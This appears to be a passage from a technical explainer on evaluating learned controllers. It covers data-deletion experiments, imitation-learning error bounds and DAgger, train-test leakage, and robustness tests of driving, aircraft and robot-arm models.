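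A full dose-response curve can serve both purposes. In the invented example, the mildest detectable fault left about 109 cut-ins, and the controller succeeded in about 83% of cut-in tests. Suppose an audit of comparable datasets found only 20 to 60 cut-ins per 10,000 episodes. Interpolating between the measured doses would give a success rate of about 53% to 74%, so the mildest detectable fault would seriously understate the danger. If the audit found 150 to 300 instead, the typical gap would lower the success rate by less than four percentage points, and the team could better spend its time recording something else.

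## What the results show about generalisation

A dose-response curve shows how much worse a controller drives as cut-ins are removed from its training data, but not why. If the success rate barely falls even when no cut-ins are left, the controller may have generalised from other traffic, or the experiment may be flawed. Generalisation would be encouraging, because the controller might then also cope with situations its developers forgot to record.

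### When behaviour holds and when it fails

There are four possible explanations when a controller still handles cut-ins after the experimenter has deleted them.

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The controller generalised | Braking for slower cars ahead carries over to cut-ins | Rule out the other three |
| Near-duplicates remained | Unlabelled cars that drift across slowly are still in the data | Search the remaining data and widen the deletion |
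| The tests never exercised the gap | Every test car cuts in so far ahead that ordinary following is enough | Stage closer and faster cut-ins |
| The controller was right for the wrong reason | It brakes whenever there is a car in the next lane | Add tests in which that car stays in its lane |

No sharp line separates the first two explanations. A controller trained on cars that take five seconds to drift across has generalised a little if it copes with a car that crosses in two seconds, and a lot if it copes with one that crosses in half a second. Experimenters should therefore report how much the test cut-ins differ from the closest remaining training examples.

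A controller that gets through 300 staged cut-ins without a collision could still have a true collision rate of about 1%, since a controller with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting through all 300.

Failure is easier to interpret. If controllers trained without cut-ins collide and the size-matched controls do not, the skill depended on the deleted examples, given the rest of the training data. But the controller might have learned the same skill from 500 extra merges, so the result doesn't prove that the team must record cut-ins.

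### Which controller the result describes

Testing 20 retrained controllers is arguably an odd way to assess the one the car maker sells, which was trained on all 10,000 episodes.

The objection is right if the question is how the finished controller handles cut-ins, because testers can stage cut-ins for that controller. Retraining shows what the training method would produce if the data lacked a situation. Tests of the finished controller can't show this for cut-ins, since it has already trained on them. Knowing this helps a team that is deciding what to record, or one that retrains its controller every month and so keeps the method much longer than any one network.

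Retraining a controller with some situations deleted gives evidence about the finished controller only by analogy. The finished controller's training data probably lack some situations too. If deleting cut-ins, merges and roadworks in turn does little harm, the unknown gaps may also be harmless. Deleting and retraining in this way is a form of cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, points out that cross-validation estimates performance under one particular way of splitting the data, not a universal property of a model. The analogy therefore holds only to the extent that the deleted situations resemble the unknown ones.

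### Why small errors grow in a closed loop

In a closed loop, a wrong steering command changes the car's position, so the next image may be unlike any in training. Recordings of good driving contain few recoveries from bad positions, because good drivers rarely get into them. Training data for imitation learning is therefore often missing such situations even before testers deliberately remove any.

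Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a drive, $\pi^*$ the expert, $\pi$ the imitator and $J$ the expected total cost of a drive, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the imitator departs from the expert's action with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

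Until its first mistake, the imitator passes through the same states as the expert, so its chance of making a mistake during the drive is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every later step also goes wrong, which adds at most $T$ to the total loss. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the expected added loss.

In the bound, $\varepsilon$ must be the error rate on the states that the expert visits in operation. Any departure from the expert's action counts as a full mistake, which suits a choice between a few actions better than a steering angle. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of $T$.

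At ten steps a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, an imitator that stayed in familiar states would make 0.06 mistakes per drive, but the bound allows an extra cost of 36 out of a possible 600. Now let cut-ins take up 5% of the steps, and let a controller that never trained on them choose wrongly in a tenth of those steps. Then

$$\varepsilon = 0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0051,$$

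and $T^2\varepsilon$ is about 1,800. Since the total cost cannot exceed 600, the bound no longer guarantees anything. A developer who measured $\varepsilon$ on data without cut-ins would still get 0.0001 and notice nothing.

Ross and his co-authors reduced this growth with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains an imitator on the recordings.
2. The imitator drives, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches.
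3. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new imitator on all of them, and returns to step 2.
4. After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the imitator that does best on validation data.

The training data then include the states that the imitator's own mistakes lead to. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$ or larger, at least one of the imitators, $\hat{\pi}$, satisfies

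$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single controller of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all the rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof assumes unlimited examples in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

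If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate of 0.0001, the 36 in the example becomes 0.3 plus the constant term. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, as in a very close cut-in, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

DAgger does not fill every gap in the training data. If no car cuts in while the imitator drives, the expert has no cut-ins to label. The imitator's own driving can also bring back cut-ins that the experimenter meant to exclude, as can happen in reinforcement learning.

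Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises an imitator for giving the expert's action a low probability. They showed that if the expert is deterministic, the imitator's shortfall in reward need only grow in proportion to the episode length $T$, even without further help from the expert. This result requires a type of controller that can represent the expert exactly and uses the same rule at every step. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the imitators' shortfall once rewards were adjusted for length.

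Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed worst-case systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with $T$. The walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow this way, so exponential growth is worth testing for but does not always occur.

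Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert keeps the system stable. Removing variety from a situation might therefore do more harm than removing the same number of examples at random. An experimenter could test this by comparing controllers trained on 50 slow cut-ins with those trained on 50 cut-ins of all speeds. However, neither analysis guarantees anything about a missing situation, since both assume that the recordings come from the conditions in which the controller will operate.

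Results from TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network, show that errors on single images don't reliably predict closed-loop failure. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, the network badly misjudged the aircraft's position from some starting points, yet the aircraft stayed on the runway. From others, the initial error was small but the aircraft eventually left the runway. None of the error thresholds tested separated safe starting points from dangerous ones. Disagreement among five versions of the network didn't either, because the versions agreed on wrong answers in some of the dangerous positions.

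### Recordings shared by training and test

Near-duplicates of test frames can also get into the training data when developers shuffle the frames of a log before splitting them into training and test sets. Most test frames will then have a nearly identical neighbour in the training set.

Shulman measured how much training on samples from the test flights helps networks predict the motion of a 27-gram Crazyflie drone. He set aside 26 complete flights for testing and built two training sets of 16,000 samples each. One set contained nothing from the test flights, while in the other, samples from those flights replaced a quarter of the original ones. He trained 20 networks on each set and had all of them predict the drone's path from the same 1,300 starting points.

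For predictions one second ahead, the error was 0.299 metres without shared flights and 0.262 metres with them, an apparent improvement of 12.1%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to 0.0011 metres. Shulman had decided beforehand to count the effect as confirmed only if the interval lay entirely below zero, so the main result is negative. The intervals for predictions half a second and two seconds ahead excluded zero, so some benefit from sharing is plausible. The experiment used a strong form of sharing, since 90.5% of the shared samples came from within the stretches of flight used in the tests.

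A first experiment with ten seeds appeared to show a large effect. A review found that the two groups had training sets of different sizes and that validation data could come from the test flights. Correcting these faults left the effect uncertain.

Differences between flights contributed 95.9% of the variance in the final estimate, and differences between seeds only 1.1%. Injection experiments may have the same problem if most of their computing time goes to retraining. Testing 20 controllers on the same ten cut-ins gives a precise result for those ten, but only a rough estimate for cut-ins in general.

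The effect also varied between manoeuvres. Sharing recordings made almost no difference on the 12 flights that traced a three-lobed path, but it reduced the error by 0.376 metres on the only test flight driven by a mixture of sine waves. A single flight proves little, but this is the pattern to expect if the training data without sharing contained many three-lobed flights and few sine-wave flights.

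Shulman also tried a second network design, which received the drone's distance from its target instead of its absolute position. For this design, the one-second interval excluded zero. However, a direct comparison of the two designs' effects found no clear difference, so this result doesn't show that the second design is more prone to leakage. The same caution applies to comparing situations. If deleting cut-ins lowers success by 6 points, give or take 5, and deleting merges lowers it by 4 points, give or take 5, only the first drop is significant. But the drops differ by 2 points, give or take 7, so the controller has not necessarily generalised better to merges.

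Leakage can make an injected gap look more or less harmful than it is. If the tests replay cut-ins from drives that are also in the full training set, the controller trained on that set has an unfair advantage, and the gap looks too harmful. If some frames from those cut-ins remain in the reduced training set, the gap looks too harmless. Splitting the data by whole drives before deleting anything prevents both errors.

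Shulman's experiment tests prediction rather than control, since the networks received the motor commands recorded in flight and their errors could not affect later commands. It holds out some flights for testing, but the training data could include other flights along the same kind of path at the same speed, so a low error would not show that the networks can predict a new manoeuvre.

### Faults and runways absent from training

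Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested controllers in closed-loop simulation on an entire type of fault left out of training. In training, a small aircraft's rudder or one of its ailerons (the surfaces that roll it) sometimes stuck in one of five positions. In the tests, the faulty surface fluttered, jumping between positions for up to ten seconds.

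All the controllers received a signal that identified the faulty surface and its position. The plain network took the signal as extra input, while the FiLM and LoRA designs used it to adjust the network's internal calculations. The table shows how far the aircraft strayed from its path, in metres, when the rudder was faulty. Each test set had 1,000 simulated flights across all three surfaces.

| Design | Average peak error, stuck | Average peak error, flutter | Worst error, stuck | Worst error, flutter |
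|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.60 | 79.41 | 36.83 | 159.91 |
| FiLM | 9.64 | 18.70 | 21.34 | 26.73 |
| LoRA | 9.74 | 20.09 | 21.55 | 29.91 |

All three designs coped with a stuck rudder, including positions between those in training, but the plain network did far worse with flutter. Controllers with the same training gap can therefore generalise very differently, so a result from retraining is specific to the training method as well as the dataset. Even a small change in method may matter. Average peak errors in rudder flutter were about 20 metres when LoRA's rank setting was 32 or 64, but more than 150 metres when it was 48. Retraining with new seeds would show whether the setting or chance caused the difference.

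The plain network handled fluttering ailerons much better than rudder faults, with a worst error of 34.29 metres. Marquis and Farhood suspect this is because its training contained twice as many aileron faults as rudder faults, since the aircraft has two ailerons. If so, the large rudder errors come partly from unrepresentative training situations. But rudder faults were harder for the other designs too, so the physics of the aircraft may explain much of the difference. Retraining with equal numbers of both faults would help separate the two explanations.

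After TaxiNet was retrained with added images of failures on one runway, the volume of starting conditions from which the aircraft would leave the runway fell by 20%. On a runway at another airport, the retrained network's prediction error was 10% lower over 125 random drives. The aircraft still failed in some places there, such as where a second runway merges from the right, which the added images did not show. From some starting positions, the retrained network did worse than the original, which the researchers attribute to forgetting.

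A safeguard can also have gaps in its training. The same researchers trained a program to recognise dangerous images from three airports, then tested it on two others. It recognised more than 95% of the dangerous images at both, but it did not predict failures caused by yellow lines well, because none of the three training runways had them.

### Robot arms and rearranged tasks

Tests of robot arms show how easily a controller can succeed for the wrong reason. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. They made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings,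 and tested three published models without retraining them.

The models succeeded in more than 90% of the standard tests but failed completely in some of the changed ones. In one group of tasks, moving the objects cut pi0.5's success rate to 38% and reduced those of OpenVLA and pi0 to zero. Moving the target object by increasing distances gave a dose-response curve, with the change to the test as the dose. Success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units for OpenVLA and pi0, and beyond about 0.4 for pi0.5.

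The models often coped with rephrased instructions, but this is weak evidence of generalisation. A model told to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and it still reached for the usual place when the bottle was gone. A controller that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rephrases them, so testers also need cases in which the right action changes. A model could also put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when given one instruction to do both.

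Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mostly repeat memorised movements. Reaching for an absent bottle is strong evidence of this, but the experiment can't show which training examples caused the behaviour, because it changed only the tests. Retraining a model with the bottle in many positions would show whether more varied training data fixes the problem.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) still uses the benchmark, running 200 trials for each combination of task group and type of change. It reports results for four types of change separately, along with their average, which exposes failures that the average alone could hide.

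These studies differ in whether they change the training data, the tests or both.

| Study | Change to training | Held out or changed in the tests | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Swapped a quarter of the samples | Whole flights | No |
| TaxiNet retraining | Added images of failures | A runway at another airport | Yes |
| Marquis and Farhood | None; compared designs trained on the same faults | Fluttering control surfaces | Yes |
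| Zhou and colleagues | None | Objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings | Yes |

None of the four studies removes a situation from a controller's training and then compares that controller with one trained on the full data in closed-loop tests of the situation. RLMutation's modified environments were also new to both the healthy and the mutated agents. The four studies show that controllers can fail outside their training conditions, but they can't show how much of a failure comes from the situation being missing from training and how much from it being hard for any controller.

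### Situations nobody thought to remove

Even a complete set of deletion experiments covers only the situations that somebody has listed. Suppose a team deletes ten situations from the training data one at a time, retrains the controller each time, and finds that it copes with the deleted situation in nine cases. This does not show that the controller will cope with 90% of unknown situations, because the ten are not a random sample. People list situations they have seen and can name, and the ones they overlook are probably rarer and less like the rest of the data. A smaller bias makes the experiments underestimate the finished controller, because it can draw on all ten situations and each retrained one on only nine.

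The list can also group situations by the wrong features. The TaxiNet researchers varied the time of day and the cloud cover. From one starting point, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night, although a tester might have expected night to be harder. The network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and at night the marking was too dark to see. An experimenter who deleted images by time of day would have had no reason to single out side markings.

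Comparing the data with an outside list, as in situation coverage, catches some omissions. A team can also estimate how many remain by having two groups draw up lists independently. If one group names 40 situations, the other names 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the second group has found half of the first group's situations. If it has also found half of all situations, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten situations are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because people who work in the same field tend to overlook the same things.
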